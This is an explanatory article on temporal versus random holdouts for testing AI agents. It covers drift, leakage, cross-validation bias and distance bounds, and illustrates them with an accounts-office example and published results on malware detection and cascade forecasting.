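# Temporal and random holdouts for testing AI agents before deployment

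## What a holdout measures and how it applies to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. An agent in an accounts office might open an invoice, look up the matching purchase order, and either schedule the payment or write to the supplier. Before an organisation lets an agent do such work, it usually tests the agent on past tasks whose correct handling it already knows. According to engineering guidance from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, teams without such tests wait for complaints, reproduce each failure by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else got worse.

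The tasks for such a trial form a holdout, a set of tasks or records that developers don't use to build a system, only to score it. Developers commonly choose a holdout in one of two ways. A random holdout is a random sample from the whole period of the data, so the test may include an invoice from March even though developers used invoices from February and April to build the agent. A temporal holdout contains only records later than those used to build the system, and the date that separates the two sets is called the cut date.

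A random holdout estimates how well the system would have done on the average past task, while a temporal holdout estimates how well it does on tasks later than anything that went into it. The temporal estimate is closer to what a deployment decision needs, since every task an agent meets at work arrives after its builders have finished. It still isn't an exact match, because the work can change again between the end of the test period and the first day of use. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, draws the same contrast for attack-detection software: a random split shows whether a model can tell the classes apart, but a team that wants to know "will the model work next month" has to split by date.

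### Why the test tasks have to be new to the system

Scoring a system on the tasks used to build it mostly measures how well it has retained those tasks. Overfitting occurs when a system learns details that are specific to the data used to build it.

Agents that learn from their own mistakes show the effect. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write down lessons from failed attempts and consult them later. The language model stayed fixed, and only the stored memory, skills or control code changed. After each update, the agent retried the tasks it had just failed and solved some of them. The researchers also tested it at intervals on a separate set of tasks, with the stored lessons frozen so that it could not learn during the test. The gains on these tasks were small, and some configurations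 got worse as lessons accumulated.

Wrong lessons explain part of this. When the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, recovery on the original tasks improved modestly, but in four of five configurations the agent's final score on the separate tasks was no higher than that of an agent with no lessons. This result applies only to learning from failures alone; lessons from successful attempts carried over considerably better. Still, an office that judged an agent learning only from failures by its retries would have seen improvement that did not carry over to new tasks.

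### What the score estimates when nothing changes

Suppose that past and future tasks come independently from one fixed source, the way repeated throws come from one die. Let x be a task, y the right response to it, and h the finished system. Let the loss ℓ be 0 when the system succeeds and 1 when it fails. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on a new task,

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

which is simply the long-run failure rate. The average loss over the holdout estimates it, and the estimate gets tighter as the holdout grows. An agent that completes 160 of 200 independently drawn tasks has an estimated success rate of 80%, with a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

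This reasoning requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, so a holdout suits an opaque system such as a language model. But the reasoning does require an assumption about where the test tasks came from. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) stresses that future error is inferred from a test score, not measured by it. The inference is valid for any model if the tester draws cases independently from the target distribution (the tasks the system will face). Without such sampling, it is not valid in general. Nickel's proofs concern recommender systems and question answering, where the data are whatever a social process recorded. An office archive is also a record of this kind, not a sample of next year's work.

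Cross-validation gets more use out of a small data set. The analyst divides the records at random into K equal parts, often 5 or 10, builds the system on all parts but one, and scores it on the part left out. The analyst repeats this until every part has served once as the test, then averages the errors. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression this average is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to other data sets from the same population than of the final model's own error. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that cross-validation typically overstates the error somewhat, because each of the K models learns from fewer records than the final model.

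The usual margins of error around a cross-validation score can be far too narrow, because every record is used for both building and testing, which makes the errors in different parts of the data correlated. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 records and 1,000 input variables, intervals that were supposed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. More data would help with this, but ordinary cross-validation would still not account for dates, because it is a random holdout repeated K times. A tenfold score from a three-year archive therefore measures performance on the average task from those three years.

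A random holdout strictly requires only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the building and test records together would leave their joint probability unchanged. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 142 datasets for prediction from tables, uses fraud detection to show that the right split depends on how a model will be used. An investigator who looks for fraud among past transactions can test on a random draw, because the cases under review come from the same historical pool as the building data. A split by date would understate the model's performance. A colleague who wants to use the same file to stop fraud as it happens needs a split by date, because a random draw would overstate the performance of models that exploit information from later records. An agent about to start work also needs a split by date, because it will handle cases that arise after its building data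 was collected.

The choice between a random and a temporal holdout can also change which system looks best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of fuel use on a Canadian Coast Guard ship, found that the ranking of two families of models reversed when they were tested on a chronological split instead of random ones.

### Drift

Drift is change over time in the tasks that arrive or in the correct response to them. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines it formally using D_t, the distribution that produces the data at time t. There is drift if D_t has a greater than zero chance of differing between two moments picked at random. The paper shows that this is equivalent to statistical dependence between data and time, so without drift, the date on a record gives no information about its contents.

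The accounts office can face two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the mix of tasks changes but the right way to handle each task stays the same. This happens if the company opens a branch in Poland and invoices in Polish grow from 2% of the inbox to 20%. In the notation above, D_t(X) has changed, where X is the task. In real drift, the right response to the same task changes. Suppose that in July the finance director lowers the threshold for a manager's signature from $5,000 to $2,000. A $3,000 invoice for chairs that the agent could have paid in June now has to wait for a signature. Here D_t(Y | X) has changed, where Y is the response.

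For agents, the boundary depends on what counts as part of the task. If the office supplies the current approval rules with every invoice, the July decision changes the input, and a competent agent may not need new training to follow it. If the agent learned the old limit in fine-tuning or has it in stored examples, it may keep applying that limit. Drift also varies in timing. A new rule takes effect overnight, a change in the customer base may take a year, and some patterns return every tax season.

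Drift makes random and temporal holdouts measure different things. A random holdout from a three-year archive estimates performance under the average conditions of those three years, while a temporal holdout from the last quarter estimates performance under that quarter's conditions. If there is no drift and the tasks are independent, the two scores should differ only by chance and by how much data was used to build each system. If there is drift, a random score that is accurate for the three years as a whole can still be a poor estimate of performance next month.

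### Leakage and AUC

Leakage is information that a system has during a test but would not have in real use. Suppose the office exports old invoices for a test and the file still contains a column with the payment date, which is blank only for rejected invoices. An agent that notices this can decide every old case correctly, but the pattern doesn't help with new invoices, where the column is always blank.

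Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields in which leakage and related errors affected 329 papers. They sort the causes into three groups. First, builders may fail to separate the building data from the test data, for instance by leaving duplicates in both or by filling in missing values from the whole file before splitting it. Second, an input may give away the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the patients' blood pressure drugs. Third, the test set may not come from the distribution the researchers make their claim about. They place temporal leakage in this third group because, when a model is supposed to predict future outcomes, no test record should be older than the building data. By that standard, a random holdout leaks whenever the claim is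 about future tasks, even if the data has no other problems.

Many studies that compare random and temporal holdouts report their results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If an agent gives each invoice a fraud score, an AUC of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen fraudulent invoice scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one 90% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Small differences in AUC are common in this literature. For models that predict clicks on advertisements, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports that AUC was about 0.014 higher on a random split than on a temporal one at one cut date, and almost the same at another. Because AUC measures only ranking, a model can have a high AUC and still give scores that are all too high, in which case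 a fixed threshold would flag too many invoices.

### The parts of an agent that past data can shape

For a simple predictive model, "the data it was built from" usually means one training file. Past data can enter an agent in more places. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes an agent system by four components: the architecture that controls the order of steps, the language models, the context each model receives (its prompt and memory), and the tools. Experience can change all four. Past data typically enter an office agent as follows.

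| Part of the agent | How past data shape it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer of the language model trains it on text up to some date, the training cutoff |
| Fine-tuning | The builder continues the training on the organisation's own past cases |
| Prompts | Someone rewrites the instructions after seeing the agent fail on old tasks |
| Worked examples | The builder pastes solved cases from the archive into the prompt |
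| Memory | The agent keeps notes from earlier runs and rereads them |
| Search index | The agent looks up old documents, messages and decisions |
| Control code and tools | The builder, or another model, revises the program around the language model until it does better on old tasks |
| Thresholds for asking a human | The builder uses past scores to set the confidence below which the agent must stop and ask |

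Building data is any data that informed one of these parts. A stored log that nobody consults is harmless and is not building data, but it becomes building data when somebody adds it to the search index. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly counts a retained record as contributing to an agent's development only if the agent later reuses it.

A cut date therefore has to apply to every row of the table. Suppose a team fine-tunes its agent on invoices up to 30 June and tests it on invoices from July onwards, but fills the search index in September from the complete archive. The split is then temporal only for the weights, and the agent can look up how an employee handled the same invoice it is being tested on.

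Parts of an agent other than the model's weights can overfit too. The control code around a language model is often called its harness, and developers now let models rewrite it automatically. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computer tasks, into 45 tasks for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% in one configuration and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% in another. The same procedure had produced clear gains when its developers scored it on the tasks they had used for tuning. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes an average of 89% of the gain from such rewriting to overfitting. Some of the rewritten programs contained ready-made solutions, and in the most extreme cases they no longer called the language model. A holdout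 can miss this overfitting when its tasks are built like the tuning tasks, and tasks drawn at random from one archive share nearly everything with the rest of that archive.

Prompts did better in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026). An automatic search tuned a research agent's instructions, using 24 tasks to compare versions. On 500 further tasks, on topics the search had never touched, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks. The paper attributes the difference to choosing a winner from few tasks with a noisy judge. Such a choice favours versions that scored well by luck, so tasks that helped to pick the final prompt belong to the building data even if the prompt quotes none of them.

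Thresholds are easy to overlook because they are single numbers. In *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in companies, the company accepts an agent's finished work if its score s is at least τ and sends it to human review otherwise. Runs on representative past workflows determine whether a given τ is good enough. *LEASH* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer and call for stronger help when uncertain, sets its thresholds at fixed quantiles of the scores on reference tasks, which it keeps separate from the final test. In both designs, the threshold reflects how confidence and success were related in the past. If an agent that processes invoices starts to receive harder ones, the same τ may let more errors through even though the model hasn't changed.

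*VERSE* (2026) tests its harness on both unused tasks and later ones. It uses three separate sets of programming tasks to develop, select and test the harness, then adds a second test with 107 tasks from a July 2026 release, all newer than any task in the three sets. The later tasks span five programming languages, and only 20 are in Python, so a different score on them may be due as much to the mix of languages as to the date.

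## How a random split raises the score when the work changes

Suppose the accounts office has ten months of logs, with the same number of steps in each month. In 25% of the steps, the invoice is for between $2,000 and $5,000. Through month 8, the correct action for these mid-sized invoices is A, to pay. The finance director then lowers the approval limit, and from month 9 the correct action is B, to send the invoice to a manager. Assume that every system the office tries is 95% accurate on the other 75% of steps.

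The simplest system picks whichever action was commonest in the past for each kind of invoice. Under a random split, A outnumbers B by four to one among the mid-sized invoices in the building data, so the system always picks A. That is right for 80% of the mid-sized invoices in the holdout, and the overall score is

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 80% = 91.25%.

For a temporal holdout, the office builds the system on months 1 to 8 and tests it on months 9 and 10. The system still picks A for mid-sized invoices, which is now always wrong, so the score falls to 0.75 × 95% = 71.25%.

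Suppose the office tries a more flexible model, such as a decision tree, and gives it the month as an input. Under a random split, the building data include mid-sized invoices from all ten months, so the model can learn to choose A up to month 8 and B afterwards. It gets every mid-sized invoice in the holdout right and scores 96.25%. When the office builds it on months 1 to 8 alone, the model has no examples of B to learn from and scores 71.25% on months 9 and 10, the same as the simple rule.

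| System | Random holdout | Months 9 and 10, built on months 1 to 8 | Month 11, rebuilt on all ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest past action | 91.25% | 71.25% | 71.25% |
| Flexible model with the month as an input | 96.25% | 71.25% | Up to 96.25% |

The last column assumes that the new limit stays in force. For the simple rule, the temporal score is the right forecast for month 11, because A still outnumbers B in the full record. B would overtake A only once the record included month 17. For the flexible model, the temporal score may be 25 points too low, depending on how the model handles months. A decision tree that splits the months at "later than 8" will choose B in month 11. A model that treats the months as ten unrelated labels has no entry for month 11 and might choose A.

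### The average month and the next month

The example is a case of a general limit. Let P_t be the distribution of tasks and correct responses in month t. If all months have equal volume, a random holdout from T months is a sample from the mixture

M = (P_1 + … + P_T) / T,

and it estimates the average of the system's monthly error rates. In the k-th month after the record ends, however, the agent faces P_(T+k).

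How far apart the two error rates can be depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For discrete distributions, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) gives the formula TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|, where the sum runs over all possible outcomes i. The tasks on which a fixed system h fails form one such event. Its probability is the error rate R, so

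|R_(T+k)(h) − R_M(h)| ≤ TV(M, P_(T+k)).

The same limit holds for partial credit, as long as the loss lies between 0 and 1. The expected loss under Q minus the expected loss under P is the sum of ℓ(i) × [Q(i) − P(i)] over all outcomes. This sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever Q exceeds P and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals TV(P, Q). Swapping P and Q gives the limit in the other direction.

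In the accounts office, mid-sized invoices with correct action A make up 20% of the mixture and none of month 11. Those with correct action B make up 5% of the mixture and 25% of month 11. All other shares are the same in both, so the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. The system that always picks A scores exactly 20 points lower in month 11, the largest drop possible under the limit. A bigger random holdout wouldn't help. With 20,000 steps, the margin of error around 91.25% would be about 0.4 points, but the score would still be 20 points too high for month 11.

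Both kinds of drift contribute to the distance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents an early bound for tasks with two possible answers, in which the error on new data is at most the error on old data plus one term for the change in the inputs (virtual drift) and another for the change in the correct labels (real drift). In the accounts office, the mix of invoices stays the same, so the whole loss comes from the change in labels.

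Total variation distance can also be far too pessimistic. If the month counts as part of the task, month 11 has no overlap with months 1 to 10, so the distance is 1 and allows any change in score, even though the rebuilt decision tree would do equally well in both periods. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, object to the closely related L1 distance for this reason and because it ignores the loss function and the systems under consideration. They replace it with a "discrepancy", the largest difference in expected loss between the two distributions for any system under consideration.

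These limits cap the difference between the two scores but don't show which is higher. The random score is usually higher because a random split also puts records from after the test date into the data used to build the system. For a test invoice from the middle of month 3, about three quarters of the building data come from later dates, compared with about 15% for one from the middle of month 9. The average over all test records is about half, while under a temporal split it is zero. In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020), models built on such data recommended products that were not yet available at the time of the test record.

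### Three sources of inflation

Later building data can raise a random score for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. To separate them, consider four error rates:

- E_random is the error that the random holdout reports.
- E_known is the error on the same holdout after the team has recomputed every input, for building and testing alike, from what the office knew on the day.
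- E_fresh is the error of that recomputed system on new tasks from the same ten months that have no connection to the building records.
- E_later is the error on tasks after the cut date, for a system built only on earlier records.

The difference between the temporal and the random result is then

E_later − E_random = (E_known − E_random) + (E_fresh − E_known) + (E_later − E_fresh).

The brackets measure, in order, the effect of features computed from later data, of dependence between neighbouring records, and of drift. For the sum to hold, the temporal test must have clean inputs and both systems must have had the same amount of building data. If the temporal system had less, some of the drift bracket comes from the smaller data set. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) removed this effect by comparing each test in date order with a test on shuffled records that used building sets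 of the same sizes.

Drift causes the whole difference in the accounts office, but it affects the two systems differently. The simple rule is the same under both splits and loses 20 points because the test tasks have changed, while the flexible model loses 25 points because the data used to build it have changed. If the flexible model were built on a random sample of all ten months, it would score 96.25% on new invoices from months 9 and 10. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) explains that, in general, when building and test data overlap in time, a model has less need to cope with change and so faces an easier problem than it would in production, and that some algorithms benefit from this more than others.

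A random split can also make the score too high when records close in time depend on each other, even if the work has no trend. Suppose two managers draw lots each morning to decide who receives certain invoices that day, and the log doesn't record the result of the draw. Under a random split, some of Tuesday's invoices are used to build the model and others to test it. A model with the date as an input can learn who was on duty on Tuesday and route all of that day's test invoices correctly. On a new day it can only guess, and on average half of its choices will be wrong.

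Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, derive the size of this effect for cross-validation. Let y be the correct answer, coded 0 or 1, and ŷ the model's answer. If the mix of tasks stays the same and each error counts as 1, then

true error − expected cross-validated error = 2 × [Cov(ŷ, y) in cross-validation − Cov(ŷ, y) in use],

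where both covariances are for given inputs. For the managers, ŷ always equals y in cross-validation, and y is a coin flip, so the first covariance is ¼. On a new day the covariance is 0. The formula gives a difference of ½, which matches the 0% error in the test and the 50% error in use. When nobody can calculate the covariances directly, Yuval and Rosset estimate them by fitting a statistical model to the data, simulating new outcomes from it and refitting the predictor each time, although they also offer faster approximations.

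A random split can be valid even when records depend on one another. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved that cross-validation is unbiased whenever the test records have the same statistical relation to the building records as future tasks will have. A random split can raise the score if the building data reveal more about the test records than they will about future tasks. An office that will keep dealing with the same suppliers may legitimately use what its records reveal about each supplier, but it won't have future invoices when it builds the system to handle them.

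The difference between dependence and drift is partly one of time scale. A manager on duty for one day creates dependence among that day's records, but if the same manager stays for six months, most analysts would call the next handover drift. A temporal holdout guards against both, unless the cut splits a single day's invoices.

**Features computed from later data** can put the answer into the inputs. Suppose the office adds the supplier's dispute rate over the full ten months to each invoice. If a supplier sent four invoices and only the third led to a dispute, all four carry a rate of 25%, including the first, even though the supplier had no disputes when that invoice arrived. If a supplier sent only one invoice, its rate is either 0% or 100%, which reveals whether that invoice led to a dispute.

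Splitting by date doesn't fix this. If the team computes the rates before splitting the file, the rates for invoices in the temporal holdout still include those invoices' own outcomes. Both scores are then too high, and the difference between them understates the problem. The team can fix this by recomputing each input as of the date of the record. The size of the error depends on whether the input carries information about the outcome. In Roth's experiments on 2,047 datasets, computing general quantities, such as the scale of each column, from the full file raised AUC by less than 0.005.

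### Rebuilding the system before use

Teams often test a system on the latest months and then rebuild it on all the data before deploying it, so the temporal score belongs to an older version of the system. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured the value of recent records on a benchmark of time-stamped tables. They kept the test data fixed and changed only how close in time the training data came to it. Closer data improved performance by an average of 1.62% across three kinds of model. The gain was largest, at 2.19%, for a model that predicts by looking up similar past records, so an agent that searches old cases may also benefit a lot from being rebuilt on recent data.

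Cai and Ye also report that a random split beat a split by date for dividing the older data into records for building models and records for choosing between them. The final test always used later data, so this result does not support testing on a random holdout.

The low temporal score in the accounts office is still useful because it measures the model's performance just after a rule changes. If the office rebuilt the flexible model at the end of month 9, it could score 96.25% on month 10. If the director then changed the correct action for mid-sized invoices again in month 11, the score would drop back to 71.25% until the next rebuild. Which figure matters more depends on how often the rules change and how quickly the office rebuilds the model.

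Rebuilding also raises the question of how far back to go. If the simple rule used only the last three months, it would switch to B by the end of month 10. But a short window contains fewer records, so its estimates are noisier. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) puts this trade-off into a formula. When an analyst estimates the current distribution over c categories from the latest r records, the expected error in total variation distance is at most

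½ √(c / r) + Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between the current distribution and any of those in the window. With 20 categories and 500 records, the first term is 0.10. Going back to 2,000 records halves it to 0.05, but Δ can grow as the window reaches further into the past. The length of a temporal holdout involves the same choice, since a longer one has a smaller margin of error but includes more outdated work.

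### Agents fitted to the logs and unmodified agents

Every system discussed so far has been fitted to the office's logs, meaning that the logs influenced at least one of its parts, such as its weights, prompt or search index. The split therefore determines which logs are used to build the system as well as which are used to test it.

For other agents, the office takes a language model as its developer supplies it, adds instructions written without consulting the logs, and scores it on old cases. No log data went into building such an agent, so no split can leak any into it. The agent is the same under either split, and the choice only decides whether the test samples average work or recent work. Yuval and Rosset's formula also shows that dependence between records adds no bias if an agent's answer depends only on the task in front of it, because both covariances are then zero for given inputs.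 Dependence does widen the margin of error, because 200 invoices from five days contain less information than 200 invoices from 200 days.

The total variation limit applies directly to an unmodified agent, and either holdout can give the higher score. Suppose the agent defaults to sending every mid-sized invoice to a manager. On a random holdout it is right for 20% of these invoices and scores 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 20% = 76.25%. On months 9 and 10 it scores 96.25%. The random holdout score is 20 points too low, and an office that relied on it might reject an agent well suited to the current rules. If the office gives the agent the approval limit in force on the day of each invoice and the agent applies it correctly, its score is 96.25% on both holdouts.

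An unmodified agent can still benefit from information it should not have. A dispute rate computed from the full archive includes the test outcomes, and the agent receives that rate as input even if nobody fitted the agent to the logs. The developer's training data may also include text from the test period. If the team uses the test results to improve the agent's prompt, the agent is no longer unmodified.

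### When the difference vanishes or reverses

Without drift, dependence or inputs computed from later data, temporal and random holdouts estimate the same error. Roth used 92 sets of currency prices as a check, reasoning that an efficient market leaves no pattern over time to exploit. The average effect of date order was close to zero and slightly negative. Splits with and without overlap in time can also look much alike when the record is short, as they did in one of Hidasi and Czapp's shopping datasets, which covered only 18 days.

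The temporal score can also be higher than the random score because later tasks are easier. Suppose no rule changes, and the agent handles routine steps with 95% accuracy and difficult ones with 60%. Difficult steps make up 25% of the full ten months but only 10% of the last two. The random score is then 86.25% and the temporal score 91.5%, although the agent's accuracy on each kind of step hasn't changed. The higher temporal score could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent, but separate scores for routine and difficult steps would show that only the mix had changed. An easier mix can also cancel out the effect of a changed rule, so two equal scores don't prove that the work has stayed the same.

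A random split can raise one measure of performance and lower another. In *Aeolus* (2025), a study of flight delays, a random split raised one model's AUC from 0.562 to 0.600 but lowered its accuracy from 77.2% to 72.8%. One possible reason is that delays were less common in the later period, so a prediction of "on time" would be right more often. That would raise accuracy in that period without improving the model's ability to rank flights by risk.

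The difference also depends on how far the test period is from the cut date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* found almost no difference in AUC at one cut date when the test period followed immediately. When the test left out the first two or three days, the AUC from the random split was higher by 0.009 to 0.019. An office that plans to run an agent for six months without rebuilding it therefore learns little about the sixth month from a test on the first week after the cut date.

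## How large the difference has been in measured datasets

Roth made the broadest controlled comparison of random and temporal testing. Roth searched 1,853 public datasets for columns that record time and found 129 candidates. In 23 of them, the column held something else, such as weekly working hours or the length of a hospital stay, and another 92 contained currency prices. The remaining 14 datasets came from outside finance and had timestamps.

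Roth compared each forward test with a size-matched control on shuffled records, because models in forward tests train on less data than models in cross-validation. Suppose a dataset has 6,000 records in date order, divided into six equal blocks. A forward test trains a model on the first block and scores it on the second, then trains another on the first two blocks and scores it on the third, and so on. The first model trains on only 1,000 records, whereas every model in fivefold cross-validation trains on 4,800. The control's AUC minus the forward test's AUC gives the effect of date order alone.

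This effect averaged +0.023 on the 14 datasets with real timestamps, so ignoring dates made the models look slightly better than they were. It averaged −0.006 on the currency prices, which Roth used to check for a false effect, and +0.002 on the 23 datasets with misleading column names. Roth treats any difference below 0.003 as possibly due to the choice of random seed.

Fourteen datasets are too few to establish a typical effect. The difference was positive in eight of them, and if positive and negative differences were equally likely, eight or more would be positive about 40% of the time. A few datasets with larger effects raise the average. Electricity prices and a drug directory each showed about +0.03, and road safety showed +0.02. Credit card fraud showed +0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 transactions, but only +0.013 on all 284,000 after the size control. If the average includes the subsample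 figure, replacing it with the full one would lower the mean from +0.023 to about +0.015. Roth warns that the difference can be larger than +0.023. The experiment could not detect inputs computed from later data, which can add much more in production systems.

Choosing a model by its score on the test data was a more consistent problem. In another of Roth's experiments, the careless procedure was to try ten model configurations on the test data and report the best score, while the clean one was to pick a configuration at random and cross-validate it. The careless procedure's score was 0.040 higher on average, and it was higher in 92% of 2,047 datasets. Part of that difference is real, since the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 88% of the difference at 2,000 records and 10% at 10,000. A team that compares ten prompts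 on a few hundred old invoices should therefore probably worry about choosing on test data at least as much as about dates. With 10,000 records, the part due to luck falls to about 0.004, and drift could easily matter more.

### Citations, hashtags and promotions

Much larger differences appear in some forecasts of how far an item will spread. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested seven models on four datasets of "cascades", in which a single item spreads from person to person. The items were hashtags on Twitter, posts on the Chinese network Weibo, physics papers gathering citations, and products promoted on the shopping site Taobao. Each model saw part of a cascade and predicted how many more shares or citations would follow. The error measure was the average squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual counts, so lower is better.

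For the physics papers, every model did worse on the temporal split than on the random split. CasFlow ranked first on the random split with an error of 1.058, but fifth on the temporal split with an error of 2.659, an increase of 151%. The smallest increase was 38%, for a model that moved up from sixth to second.

The pattern was different in the other three records. On Twitter, six of the seven models had a lower error on the temporal split than on the random one, as did four of the seven on each of Weibo and Taobao. A team that had looked only at hashtags would have concluded that random splits slightly overstated the models' error.

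The two tests use different prediction tasks, which may explain part of the difference in results. In the random split, the model uses each item's activity during a fixed period after it first appears to predict its activity in the next period. In the temporal split, Peng and colleagues divide the calendar into four equal windows, and the model uses an item's activity in one window to predict its activity in the next, whatever the item's age. The windows last five years for citations and two days for hashtags. The test items can therefore include both new papers and ten-year-old ones, and five years of citations may be harder to predict for such a mixture. The design does not separate this effect from that of the split, so the 151% figure cannot be attributed to leakage or drift alone.

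Peng and colleagues also scored how much each dataset changed from one window to the next by averaging the turnover in users, the turnover in items and the change in how bursty the activity was. Twitter had the highest score, 0.482, yet most models did better on it under the temporal split than under the random one. The citation dataset scored 0.405. High turnover in users and items was evidently not enough to make a random split optimistic. The mix of users and items can change while the relation a model needs to learn stays much the same, as with virtual drift in the accounts office.

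### Android malware

Malware detection has been a popular place to measure the effect of time, because attackers keep changing their software and AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated Android apps. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

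*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two published malware detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN is a linear model that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app's functions call one another. The researchers compared tenfold cross-validation over all three years with a temporal test that trained each detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. They also varied the share of malware, which they estimate at about 10% of real apps.

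| Detector | Malware share when building and testing | F1, random | F1, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN | 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.97 | 0.96 |

At a realistic share of malware, the temporal test cut F1 by a third for one detector and by more than half for the other. At 90% malware the difference almost disappears, but only because the test is too easy. A program that flagged every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. A test set with the wrong mix of cases can therefore hide a large effect of time. An office could have a similar problem if it tests its agent mostly on disputed invoices when most real invoices are routine.

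Because a single score hides any decline within the test period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k of the test and N is the number of months, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2,

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. This is the average monthly score, except that the first and last months count half as much as the others. A detector that is perfect in every month has an AUT of 1.

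*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that takes the same inputs as DREBIN. In cross-validation, DREBIN reached an F1 of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When trained on the 2014 apps and tested on those from the following four years, they scored 0.47 and 0.36, with AUTs of 0.50 and 0.49. Performance fell unevenly. DREBIN's AUT was 0.75 over the first three months, 0.31 over months 25 to 27, 0.55 over months 43 to 45 and 0.14 over the last three.

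Most of the fall from 0.85 to 0.47 reflects how little data the detectors had in the temporal test and how long they went without an update, rather than error in the random split. Cross-validation trained each detector on nine tenths of a five-year record, while the temporal test trained it on one year and left it unchanged for the next four. No control matched the amount of training data. When Kan and colleagues rebuilt the detectors every month on all the apps seen so far, the AUT over the same 48 months rose to 0.79 for DREBIN and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, 0.06 and 0.02 below cross-validation. The random score would have been a fairly good forecast for a company that rebuilt its detector every month.

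Monthly rebuilding requires a correct label for every new app, 201,490 of them in this case. Labeling only the apps the detector is least certain about takes less work. With labels for 1% of the apps each month, 1,993 in total, AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.63 for DREBIN and from 0.49 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin.

Other kinds of malware changed less. A detector for Windows programs, built on three months of data, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its F1 fell in January 2018, and the dataset's creators had deliberately included harder-to-detect malware from that month on. A detector for malicious PDF files, built on four weeks of data, had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks. Kan and colleagues point to the slower development of Windows and the stable PDF format, but note that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear.

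**The choice of cut date** turned out to matter almost as much as the choice between random and temporal testing. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, built detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. These are the AUTs for three of their five detectors on one of their two datasets:

| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
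|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

MalScan, which analyses an app as a graph, looks best in the last pair and clearly worst in the other three. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several cut dates. The cut date made an even larger difference in *AndroTruth* (2025), which covers the harder task of sorting malware into families. Both of its classifiers did much worse on splits by year than in random fivefold tests. One had an accuracy of about 3% when the cut fell in 2020 or 2021 and 75.6% when it fell in 2022, even though the test included only families that also appeared in the data used to build it.

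Splitting by date doesn't remove shortcuts that have nothing to do with time. In an experiment without a temporal split, Chow and colleagues trained the malware detector DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from other stores. Its F1 was 0.90 on test data with the same arrangement but 0.08 when the stores were swapped, so the model had mostly learned to recognise the store.

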